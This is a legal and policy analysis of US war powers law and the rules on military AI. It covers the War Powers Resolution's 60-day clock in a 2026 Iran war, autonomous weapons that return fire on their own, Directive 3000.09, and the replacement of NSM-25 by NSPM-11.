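Just Security objects that the Office of Legal Counsel had approved the Haiti deployment partly because no bombardment came first, and the Libya campaign partly because no ground troops would follow. The Venezuela raid involved both bombardment and ground troops. Jack Goldsmith, who once led the office, wrote in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that he knew of no episode in which the office's test had stopped a president from using force.

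AI could make the test even easier to pass. Unmanned systems reduce expected US casualties, and faster targeting can shorten a campaign, so an operation could do enormous damage abroad and still look limited in both US casualties and duration. The risk of escalation could make the test harder to pass, since a country may retaliate even if the aircraft that attacked it had no pilot. The office's wording also leaves some room for a stricter reading, because it describes risk to US personnel as typical of wars, not as a requirement.

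### The War Powers Resolution, step by step

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, adds duties for operations that Congress has not authorized. Before sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance." The statute does not specify which members to consult or how much to tell them, and those members cannot veto the operation.

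The president must report to Congress in writing within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities, sending forces equipped for combat into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging such a force already there. The report must give the reasons for the deployment, the legal authority for it and its estimated scope and duration.

Only actual or imminent hostilities start the 60-day clock. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the count begins when the president submits the report or when it is due, whichever comes first, so a president cannot avoid the clock by not filing. After 60 days, the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorized the operation. The president can extend this deadline by up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

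Congress also gave itself a way to end an operation early by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in an immigration law, and most lawyers now consider this one unconstitutional too. The alternative is a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to stop a president determined to continue.

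At no step does the president have to disclose whether AI chose the targets or fired the weapons. Everything depends on the word "hostilities."

### Are strikes that risk no Americans "hostilities"?

Congress meant the word "hostilities" broadly. The House committee that drafted the War Powers Resolution chose it over "armed conflict" because it covered more, and the committee's report said it included "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear danger of armed conflict. In a 1975 letter to Congress, the State Department's legal adviser proposed defining hostilities more narrowly, as a situation in which US units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile units. On this view, hostilities were imminent only if enemy fire seriously threatened the safety of US forces.

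Neither definition excludes air strikes. That argument came in 2011, when the NATO campaign in Libya was about to pass 60 days. According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, the Obama administration overrode the Office of Legal Counsel and said that US operations were not hostilities because of four factors in combination:

- US forces had a limited mission in support of NATO.
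- They faced little danger, since there were no ground troops.
- The risk of escalation was low.
- The US used limited means, mainly strikes on air defenses and occasional strikes by Predator drones.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee disagreed. It approved, with votes from both parties, a text stating that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities.

The Trump administration went further in 2025. On September 2 it began air strikes on boats that it accused of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and later the Pacific. It reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, which put the deadline at November 3. By November 2 the United States had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. As the deadline approached, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel reportedly told a group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official justified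 this to the *Washington Post* by saying that the resolution applied to putting service members "in harm's way," and that drones launched from distant ships did not do that.

This theory covers far more than the Libya argument did. The Obama administration relied on the mission's limited scope, the low risk of escalation and the safety of U.S. forces. The official's explanation relies almost entirely on the distance of U.S. forces from the fighting. If the official is right, a president could run a long campaign with drones or autonomous weapons without ever starting the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, however many people the campaign killed.

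Critics reply that presidents have repeatedly reported such strikes as hostilities, even when few Americans were at risk. Just Security lists the Clinton administration's cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, the Obama administration's strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and the first Trump administration's strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL points out that Congress has also taken this view. It cites a 2019 resolution that counted refueling other countries' aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and a 2020 resolution that counted the drone strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Majorities in Congress passed both, but Trump vetoed them, so they did not change the law.

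The earlier reports are good evidence, but presidents usually describe a report as "consistent with" the resolution without naming the provision that required it, which lets them argue later that they never conceded hostilities. That argument is hard to make about the boat strikes. They took place at sea, and no combat-equipped force had entered another country, so neither of the other triggers for a report fits. The administration would have to explain why the same kind of strike was hostilities in September and something else in November. It also claimed to be in an armed conflict with the smugglers, and Congress chose the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict."

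### How the clock ran in the war with Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, in which AI helped to find targets, the Trump administration tried a different way around the deadline. The fighting began on February 28 and Trump reported it on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1. On April 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a congressional hearing that the clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, according to PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*. On May 1, Trump wrote to Congress that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7 and that the hostilities had "terminated."

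Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argues that the clock never stopped. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and the Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War. On April 19 a US destroyer disabled an Iranian-flagged ship with gunfire, and Marines seized it. Three days after the letter, US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles in the Strait of Hormuz and destroyed six speedboats.

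The statute covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones, and the executive's own definition of imminent hostilities requires only a serious risk from enemy fire. A navy enforcing a blockade while the president threatens new strikes seems to face that risk, even if the ship did not shoot back and Trump's statement about exchanges of fire was literally true on May 1.

Earlier presidents had also divided one conflict into many, a practice critics call "salami slicing." During the "Tanker War" of 1987–88, the Reagan administration filed a separate report for each clash with Iran and sometimes added that it considered the matter closed. The Biden administration did much the same with strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria.

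The House voted on June 3 to end US hostilities against Iran (Scripps News, *House approves war powers resolution, seeking end of US hostilities against Iran*, 2026), and the Senate followed on June 23. The resolution was the first measure against the current war to pass both chambers (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*). However, it lacked the force of law, and Trump did not comply, according to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office.

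US strikes resumed on July 7. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10 (O'Brien, Shane and Satter, *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran*, 2026), and the administration held that a new 60-day period had begun (Zengerle, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff replied that this had "no foundation in law" (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff Files New War Powers Resolution After Collapse of U.S.-Iran Ceasefire*, 2026). The new period ran out in early September, and public accounts do not make clear how the administration dealt with that date. On September 24, another Senate war powers measure failed by 49 votes to 50 (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*).

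The war was still going on in late November. Democrats had by then won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still be far short of the votes to override a veto. Courts have so far dismissed suits to enforce the deadline, but Anderson observes that the deadline has had some effect because presidents adjust their operations and legal arguments to appear to comply.

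Even a president who strictly obeyed the 60-day limit would have more freedom than in 1973. At the pace of the first day's strikes on Iran, a president can finish a very large bombing campaign before the deadline, and only consultation beforehand would give Congress a chance to influence it.

### A hypothetical: an unmanned boat returns fire

Suppose the Navy sends an armed boat with no crew to patrol international waters, and the nearest American sailor is 500 miles away. Foreign patrol craft shoot at it. Following a standing instruction to defend the boat, its software fires back without anyone approving the shot, sinking one of the craft and killing the sailors on board.

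The statute does not define "United States Armed Forces," so a government lawyer could argue that the term covers only people and excludes the boat. Past practice suggests otherwise. The Obama administration defended its Predator strikes in Libya as limited and did not argue that drones fall outside the armed forces. The September 2025 report to Congress covered a campaign that relied largely on drones.

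If the boat does count, the next issue is whether the clash amounted to hostilities. It fits the House report and matches the 1975 definition almost word for word, because a US unit exchanged fire with a hostile unit. Under the theory behind the boat strikes, it would not be hostilities, because nobody was in danger.

The executive could also argue that it never "introduced" forces into hostilities. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* traces this theory to a 1980 Office of Legal Counsel opinion suggesting that strictly defensive action might not count as an introduction. The Biden administration used the theory during its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. The argument would be less convincing if the Navy had sent the boat somewhere an attack was likely, because the deployment itself might then have put US forces into imminent hostilities. But the executive defines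 imminent hostilities by the risk to its forces, and the boat has no crew.

The rule on forces equipped for combat would not help either. It applies only in foreign territory, airspace or waters, and the executive defines forces as equipped for combat if they carry mortars or weapons that need more than one person to operate. A gun that needs no operator might fall outside that definition, even in another country's waters.

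A reporting duty that Congress added in 2023 closes part of the gap. As Anderson explains, it applies whenever US forces take part in an attack or hostilities, even in self-defense. Congress should therefore hear about the clash, unless the government claims that the boat is not part of the armed forces. Such a report does not start the 60-day clock, so Congress would be notified but have no say under the executive's reading. The clock would start under the House committee's reading, but that would matter only if more fighting followed, and the executive could call each new clash a separate incident.

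If the other country retaliated against a crewed US warship, everyone would agree that hostilities had begun, but software would already have fired the shots that led to the retaliation.

### Who decides on war when a machine responds?

In her 2024 paper *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, Ashley Deeks argues that letting a machine respond to attacks by itself may in effect delegate to it the decision to start a war. She discusses the paper in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She notes that presidents already delegate decisions on force to people. Eisenhower authorized seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and recent presidents have let the military carry out some cyberattacks without asking them first. Governments may soon want machines to respond by themselves because a hypersonic missile could arrive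 before anyone had time to decide. A cyber defense system might answer an attack on a base by setting off code already hidden in the attacker's networks and causing physical damage there.

She sees the same dangers in this as in delegation to officials. It can weaken civilian control, the delegate may act in ways the president did not intend, and outsiders may not be able to tell who made the decision. She wants Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight.

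The argument that the president, not the software, makes the decision to use force is convincing when the software applies a simple rule the president approved in advance, such as shooting down any missile on course to hit a ship. It is much less convincing when the software has to determine whether something is an attack at all, which country is behind it and how much force to use in reply. A president who approved such a system months earlier could not have known what it would do in a particular crisis, and the person who set its limits might have had more influence on the result.

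The best legal support for delegation is the president's power to repel sudden attacks. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), which arose from Lincoln's blockade of the South, the Supreme Court accepted that a president may meet an attack without waiting for Congress. If another country really has attacked, it has started the war, and the machine only carries out a power the president already has. A 1981 Office of Legal Counsel opinion also offers some support. It described the president's ultimate responsibilities as commander in chief as "nondelegable," but allowed arrangements with subordinates so that the chain of command works quickly in an emergency. The opinion concerned human subordinates, so applying it to software would be a new step.

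The president's power to repel attacks depends on there being an attack. If a sensor mistakes a flock of birds or a test launch for incoming missiles, a counterstrike on another country's territory would start a war. A president who lacks the power to start that war cannot delegate it to a machine. A system that blamed a cyberattack on the wrong government would create the same problem. People make these mistakes too, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, but an officer can hesitate or call a superior, while an automatic system would have to be designed to do so.

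A response can also go beyond repelling the attack. Intercepting a missile ends the immediate threat and rarely kills anyone, while bombing the launch site or the capital may turn one incident into a war. The constitutional case for delegation is therefore strong for interception but weak for automatic counterattacks, especially if there is time to ask the president.

### May Congress keep AI out of command?

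In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed a ban on spending for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for one, without meaningful human control. The ban would have applied even after a nuclear attack on the United States. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) examines whether it would be constitutional. Congress has since enacted milder provisions on nuclear command, but the paper's analysis also applies to other limits on military AI.

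Opponents of a ban have two main arguments. One is that the commander in chief chooses the tactics in a war, so Congress can no more forbid a method of launching a weapon than it can order a regiment to advance. The other, based on the chain of command, is that if the president may choose any officer for a task, he may also choose a machine. In 1860 the attorney general told President Buchanan that he had the right to decide which officer should perform any particular duty. The Office of Legal Counsel used similar reasoning in 1996 against a bill that would have kept US troops from serving under United Nations command.

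Supporters of a ban can reply that prohibiting a whole type of system sets weapons policy rather than issuing a tactical order. Congress decides which weapons the military may build, and since 1946 it has regulated who holds nuclear weapons and how the military handles them. A ban might also protect the president's authority, because it would keep a machine from making the president's decision.

There is little precedent on either side. Deeks and Waxman found only one case in which Congress had restricted the use of an existing weapon, the anti-personnel mine, and Congress repealed that restriction before it affected military practice. They found no statute that required a president to make a military decision himself. Under the 1981 opinion, Congress can forbid the president to delegate a power granted by statute. The opinion gives much less support for such a rule when the president is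 using his own constitutional power to defend the country.

Deeks and Waxman do not predict who would win. They think claims about the president's exclusive control of tactics are often overstated, but that a president might lawfully override a ban in an extreme emergency if it endangered the nation's survival. They suggest that Congress could write the ban more safely as a refusal to pay for developing an autonomous launch system, which would rest on its power to decide what weapons the country has. The president would then have no such system to use, so the argument about tactics would hardly arise.

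This solution works best for equipment that the military has not yet built. It is harder to apply to decision-support software, which the Pentagon already uses for many purposes and can adapt to new ones without buying a new weapon. The Markey proposal would also have left a major risk in place, because it would still have allowed the use of an AI system that gave the president a false warning of incoming missiles, as long as a person ordered the launch.

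### Two existing ways of telling Congress

Where Congress can't or won't require approval, it can require notice, as it already does for covert action. Covert action is an attempt by the United States to influence conditions abroad while intending to hide its role. Before an agency begins one, the president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can come up to 48 hours after the decision, but it cannot approve anything an agency has already done.

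The president must normally report the finding to the two intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight members: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. He must also report significant changes to an approved action. None of these members can veto the action, but the president must take personal responsibility for it in writing.

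For the military, a separate statute requires the secretary of defense to notify the armed services and defense appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation," so Congress learns of the operation only once it has happened. The term covers lethal and capture operations against particular people, and certain operations in self-defense, when they take place outside declared theaters of active armed conflict.

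Neither duty depends on whether AI was used. A finding could describe a covert drone campaign without mentioning that an algorithm proposes the targets. It is unclear whether handing that task to an algorithm later would count as a significant change. A notice of a lethal operation could name the person killed and leave out the software that identified him. The operations where AI produces the most targets may also be exempt from such notice, because large campaigns tend to take place in declared theaters of conflict.

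Congress has tied notice to a technology before, in another statute that requires the secretary of defense to report sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. A similar rule for AI could require notice when the military first lets a system nominate people as targets or return fire by itself, and again when it expands that authority. Committees would then receive a report on each new permission rather than on each of the thousands of recommendations that might follow.

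## What do presidential and Pentagon rules require before AI is used in an attack?

Most of the detailed US rules on AI in attacks come from the executive branch, which can change them without a vote in Congress. From October 2024, a presidential memorandum required agencies to test high-impact AI, weigh its risks and train its users before relying on it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced that memorandum with one that keeps some of its aims but leaves most specific duties to later policies. The Pentagon's main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. It largely does not cover software that only recommends targets, although recommending targets is the main reported use of AI in the war with Iran.

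### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. It required agencies to manage specific risks from AI, including poor performance on tasks outside a system's training and users' tendency to rely too much on AI (White House, 2024). A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024), set out the detailed duties.

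The framework prohibited nine uses of AI, two of which directly concern attacks. Agencies could not use AI to estimate casualties before a strike, or to identify whether civilians were present, without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff. They also could not remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

A second group of uses was allowed but counted as "high impact" because the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, rights or national security. Agencies had to presume a use was high impact if, for example, the AI significantly influenced whether they classified someone as a suspected terrorist and that label could affect the person's safety. This presumption would have covered a US system that worked as the Israeli officers described Lavender.

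Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data, and not use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks;
- test it in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
- train its operators in its limits and take steps against automation bias;
- make clear who was accountable for decisions based on it, and keep monitoring it in use.

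Some of these duties address known weaknesses of military AI. Realistic testing, for instance, should reveal whether a model performs badly in snow. But each agency judged for itself whether it had tested enough. Its chief AI officer could also waive any of these duties for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or privacy, unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security.

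The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days. The public would get only an annual count of waivers. Agencies also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. Because the inventory described kinds of use rather than individual strikes, it could not have shown whether Maven helped select the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

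### What the 2026 memorandum changed

Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum has four pillars. "Adoption" means removing unnecessary barriers to rapid use, and "adaptation" means drawing on commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers. "Assurance" covers testing, reliability and protection against suppliers who might disable a system. "Accountability" covers civil liberties and commanders' responsibility.

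| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including untested casualty estimates | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Most of the list disappeared |
| High-impact uses | Agencies had to identify them and add safeguards | No such category | Disappeared |
| Risk assessment | Required in each case, with a duty not to use AI that failed it | A joint risk strategy, due in 120 days | Case-by-case duty disappeared; strategy deferred |
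| Testing | Realistic tests before use, with outside evaluation where practicable | Rigorous testing of all AI; standard methods due in 120 days | Survived in general terms; details deferred |
| Training | Instruction on each system's limits, plus steps against automation bias | A general AI curriculum, due in 120 days | Survived in general terms; details deferred |
| Inventory | Yearly, to the national security adviser | Unspecified reporting requirements in a policy due in 90 days | Deferred |
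| Waivers of safety practices | Up to a year, renewable, with a public count | None, since there are no listed practices to waive | Disappeared |

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The comparison supports that reading, except that NSPM-11 requires testing for all AI that national security agencies adopt, not only for high-impact uses. But it does not specify what an agency should do if a system performs badly, whereas the framework directed agencies not to use it.

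One paragraph of NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting "these obligations," which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. The paragraph adds nothing about civilian deaths abroad, for which commanders remain responsible under the law of war. Its ban on unlawful surveillance also adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal.

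The current requirements depend largely on documents that NSPM-11 called for by September 3, 2026. One is a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate." It could restore many of the old duties, but it is unclear whether it appeared on time. Another is a classified annex, which the public cannot assess. The old rules ended on June 5, up to three months before their replacements were due, and US strikes on Iran resumed on July 7. Agencies may have kept some of the old practices during that period, but NSM-25 no longer required them to.

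### Directive 3000.09 and senior review

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, published an annotated guide to the new version. The directive sets standards for design, testing and training, and adds an approval process for some autonomous weapons, but it does not ban any type of weapon.

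Whether a weapon needs that approval depends first on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups," that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage is called "operator-supervised" but still counts as autonomous.

A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

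Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it. Both approvals require the undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The undersecretary for research and engineering must also approve the weapon the first time, and the undersecretary for acquisition the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for instructions if it can't. A new algorithm or a new kind of target requires another review if it would make the weapon substantially different from the one they approved.

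The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels by engaging equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

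These exemptions could matter for an uncrewed armed boat that returns fire by itself. If an operator could stop the boat remotely, and the Pentagon treated an attacking patrol craft as equipment, the boat could enter service without senior review, even though its shots might draw the United States into a larger conflict.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to disclose it. A president who wants a weapon quickly therefore needs only the agreement of a subordinate in the department.

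Nobody outside the government can easily tell how often officials have used the review process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming." The lack of known reviews might mean few US weapons needed one, or that the reviews were secret.

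### Why target recommendations fall largely outside the directive

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." Maven is a decision-support system, and other equipment carries out the strike. If the Pentagon treats Maven as separate from the weapons it helps to direct, Maven would not have to meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and approval. The Pentagon could then replace one language model in Maven with another without triggering a new review under the directive.

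If the software is built into a weapon, the weapon must meet the directive's standards for testing and design, but it still needs no senior approval as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. The directive lists identifying possible targets, showing them to an operator and ranking them as functions of semi-autonomous weapons, which don't require that approval. The software's recommendations can therefore strongly influence a lethal decision without any senior reviewer having examined it.

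Directive 3000.09 does not cover AI target recommendations. The 2024 framework partly filled this gap until Trump rescinded it in June 2026. It left AI in weapons to the directive, but its own rules could apply to other software that served as a principal basis for a dangerous decision. The rescission removed the presidential rule that most clearly applied to target recommendations.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring tools like Maven under the directive's testing standards. It would not require senior approval, because a person would still select the targets, so the system would count as semi-autonomous. To require that approval, the Pentagon would also have to narrow the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

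The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. It would therefore not require approval for a program that automatically responds to a cyberattack by damaging equipment in another country, even if that response risked starting a war.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Neither the directive nor any international agreement defines the phrase. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

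Some flexibility is justified because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, while planners may have days to study a building. The same review requirement for both would either leave the ship undefended or demand too little of the planners. But the directive could have set different minimums for different situations, and it sets none, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target would not clearly violate it.

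The wording also concerns what a weapon allows people to do, not how much time a commander gives them to do it. The directive separately requires people who use these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, and the military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. A well-designed weapon with trained operators could meet these requirements on paper even if its commander sent targets too fast for anyone to check. The directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require units to record how long reviewers spent on each target or which recommendations they rejected.

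### The overdue update

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. The department may have revised its practice internally.

The order gave few details about what to change. The new version had to respect the chain of command and fit NSPM-11's general policy, which includes both removing barriers to rapid deployment and keeping AI reliable and controllable. Officials could satisfy the order by tightening the definitions or by widening the exemptions.

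Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly-fire deaths. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The current directive mostly does not cover the risk from targeting recommendations.

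The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027. Some members of Congress want to write the directive into law, and a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

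### Legal review of weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from senior approval. Lawyers must check that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Weapons that need senior approval go through a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before forces receive them.

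The legal review examines a weapon and its intended use, not each later strike. Test data is therefore essential for AI, because lawyers who see results from only one climate could approve a use that is indiscriminate in another. Software updates raise a similar problem, because the directive requires a legal review of modifications but does not specify whether retraining a model always counts as a modification.

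The duty does not extend to decision-support software that is not part of a weapon, so this directive does not require anyone to review such software before it is used. The law of war still applies to a strike that Maven recommended, and a military lawyer may advise on it. But the lawyer would be assessing one target, often from information that the software had helped to assemble.

### The civilian-harm program and casualty figures

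The Pentagon's program to reduce civilian harm applied to military operations in general, whether or not a system counted as a weapon. It could therefore have caught mistakes that Directive 3000.09 would miss, because its maps showed where civilians were and object-recognition software does not. The Trump administration has since ended the program and cut specialist staff, as Allam and Zhang reported.

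At least one of the written rules apparently remained in force after the cuts. In June 2026, the Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) still cited the department's 2023 instruction on civilian harm as a standard for credible casualty figures. (The Congressional Research Service explains that "Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) The citation does not show whether commands had enough staff to follow the instruction.

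The June document, Directive-type Memorandum 26-001, is a new rule that carries out a law Congress passed in December 2024. It forbids officials to publicly cite casualty figures as authoritative if they come from a US-designated terrorist organization, a government body that such an organization controls, or a source that relies on either. If officials have no credible figure from another source, they must not estimate one and must state that the department cannot provide an assessment at this time. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and expires a year later.

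The department justifies the rule by saying that armed groups manipulate death tolls for propaganda. That concern is legitimate, but the rule could leave the public with no official figure. In territory that such a group controls, local authorities may be the only people counting the dead. The Pentagon would then need its own investigators, but it has cut the staff who specialized in civilian harm. It is less clear how the rule applies in Iran, because the United States has designated the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization but not the whole Iranian government.

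The memorandum does not mention AI. It directs officials to keep records under the department's existing rules, but does not require them to record whether software recommended the target. Even a complete record of the deaths might therefore show nothing about AI's role.

### Speed, suppliers and enforcement

In NSPM-11, the White House argues that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and let the military become dangerously dependent on single vendors. It says that rival countries use military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that better AI can protect US troops and make strikes more precise. It also argues that the chain of command, from elected leaders down to the troops, already provides accountability.

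The concern about speed is reasonable, since slow approval could leave troops without a tool that would protect them. But the memorandum gives no example of a system that NSM-25 delayed, and the old framework allowed waivers when a safety practice would impede critical operations. NSM-25 was still in force in February 2026, when US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Its rules don't seem to have been much of an obstacle, because either they allowed very rapid use of AI or the military was not following them closely.

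Dependence on one supplier is a danger because a company can fail, raise its prices or refuse certain uses. But this is mainly a purchasing problem, and a risk assessment does not prevent an agency from buying from several companies. NSM-25 had told officials to simplify purchasing so that more companies could compete.

Critics object that the new approach replaces specific safeguards with general promises. The privacy group EPIC contends in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum's wording supports this criticism for now, although the governance policy could add detail. Dissatisfaction with the Pentagon's rules predates Trump's memorandum. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

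Outsiders had no way to enforce the rules before Trump's changes either. NSPM-11 and the 2024 framework both state that they create no rights enforceable against the government. A survivor of a mistaken strike could not have sued under either, and a member of Congress could not have blocked a waiver. The framework gave officials much more specific instructions, but it also relied on the executive branch to enforce them, and Trump ended it about 19 months after Biden's White House issued it.

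## What has Congress required of military AI by statute?

Trump could end the 2024 framework by signing another memorandum, but he can't repeal a statute that way. Current statutes, however, require little of the Pentagon before it uses AI in an attack. Mostly, it must tell Congress about autonomous weapons, and no statute appears to set specific conditions for using software that recommends targets.

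Senators proposed much stricter rules in May and June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee put many of them into its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees released final texts on December 8, but as of December 9 the bill was not yet law.

### The laws in force

Section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons. The committees may therefore learn of a weaker rule only after it has taken effect. If the Pentagon has already made the update that Trump ordered by September 3, it must tell the committees even if it has not published the new text.

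Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report to the same committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees should therefore know whether any weapon has gone through the senior review that the Pentagon won't discuss in public. But the reports need not mention Maven, because it is a decision-support system rather than a lethal autonomous weapon. The fiscal 2026 act added a requirement, absent from the directive, to notify the committees when officials waive the senior review.

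The provision on nuclear weapons is weaker still. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions." The policy does not forbid any particular system, and no event triggers a report under it. Like the ban Senator Markey proposed in 2023, it also does little about AI that gives the president a false warning.

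The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) shows that the act was mainly about buying weapons faster. Two of its AI sections deal with future policy. One requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The other creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must produce long-range forecasts, Fox News reported. The steering committee's report to the defense committees is due by the end of January 2027. Neither section specifies what a commander must do before relying on a target recommendation.

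These laws give Congress information but no veto. Committees that object to a waiver can hold a hearing, cut funding or write a new law, but forces can use the weapon in the meantime.

### Six bills in the Senate

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, five of them from Democrats alone. Arms Control Today attributes this burst of interest to unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under such a contract, the law becomes the main limit on what the military may do with a model. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) also describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.
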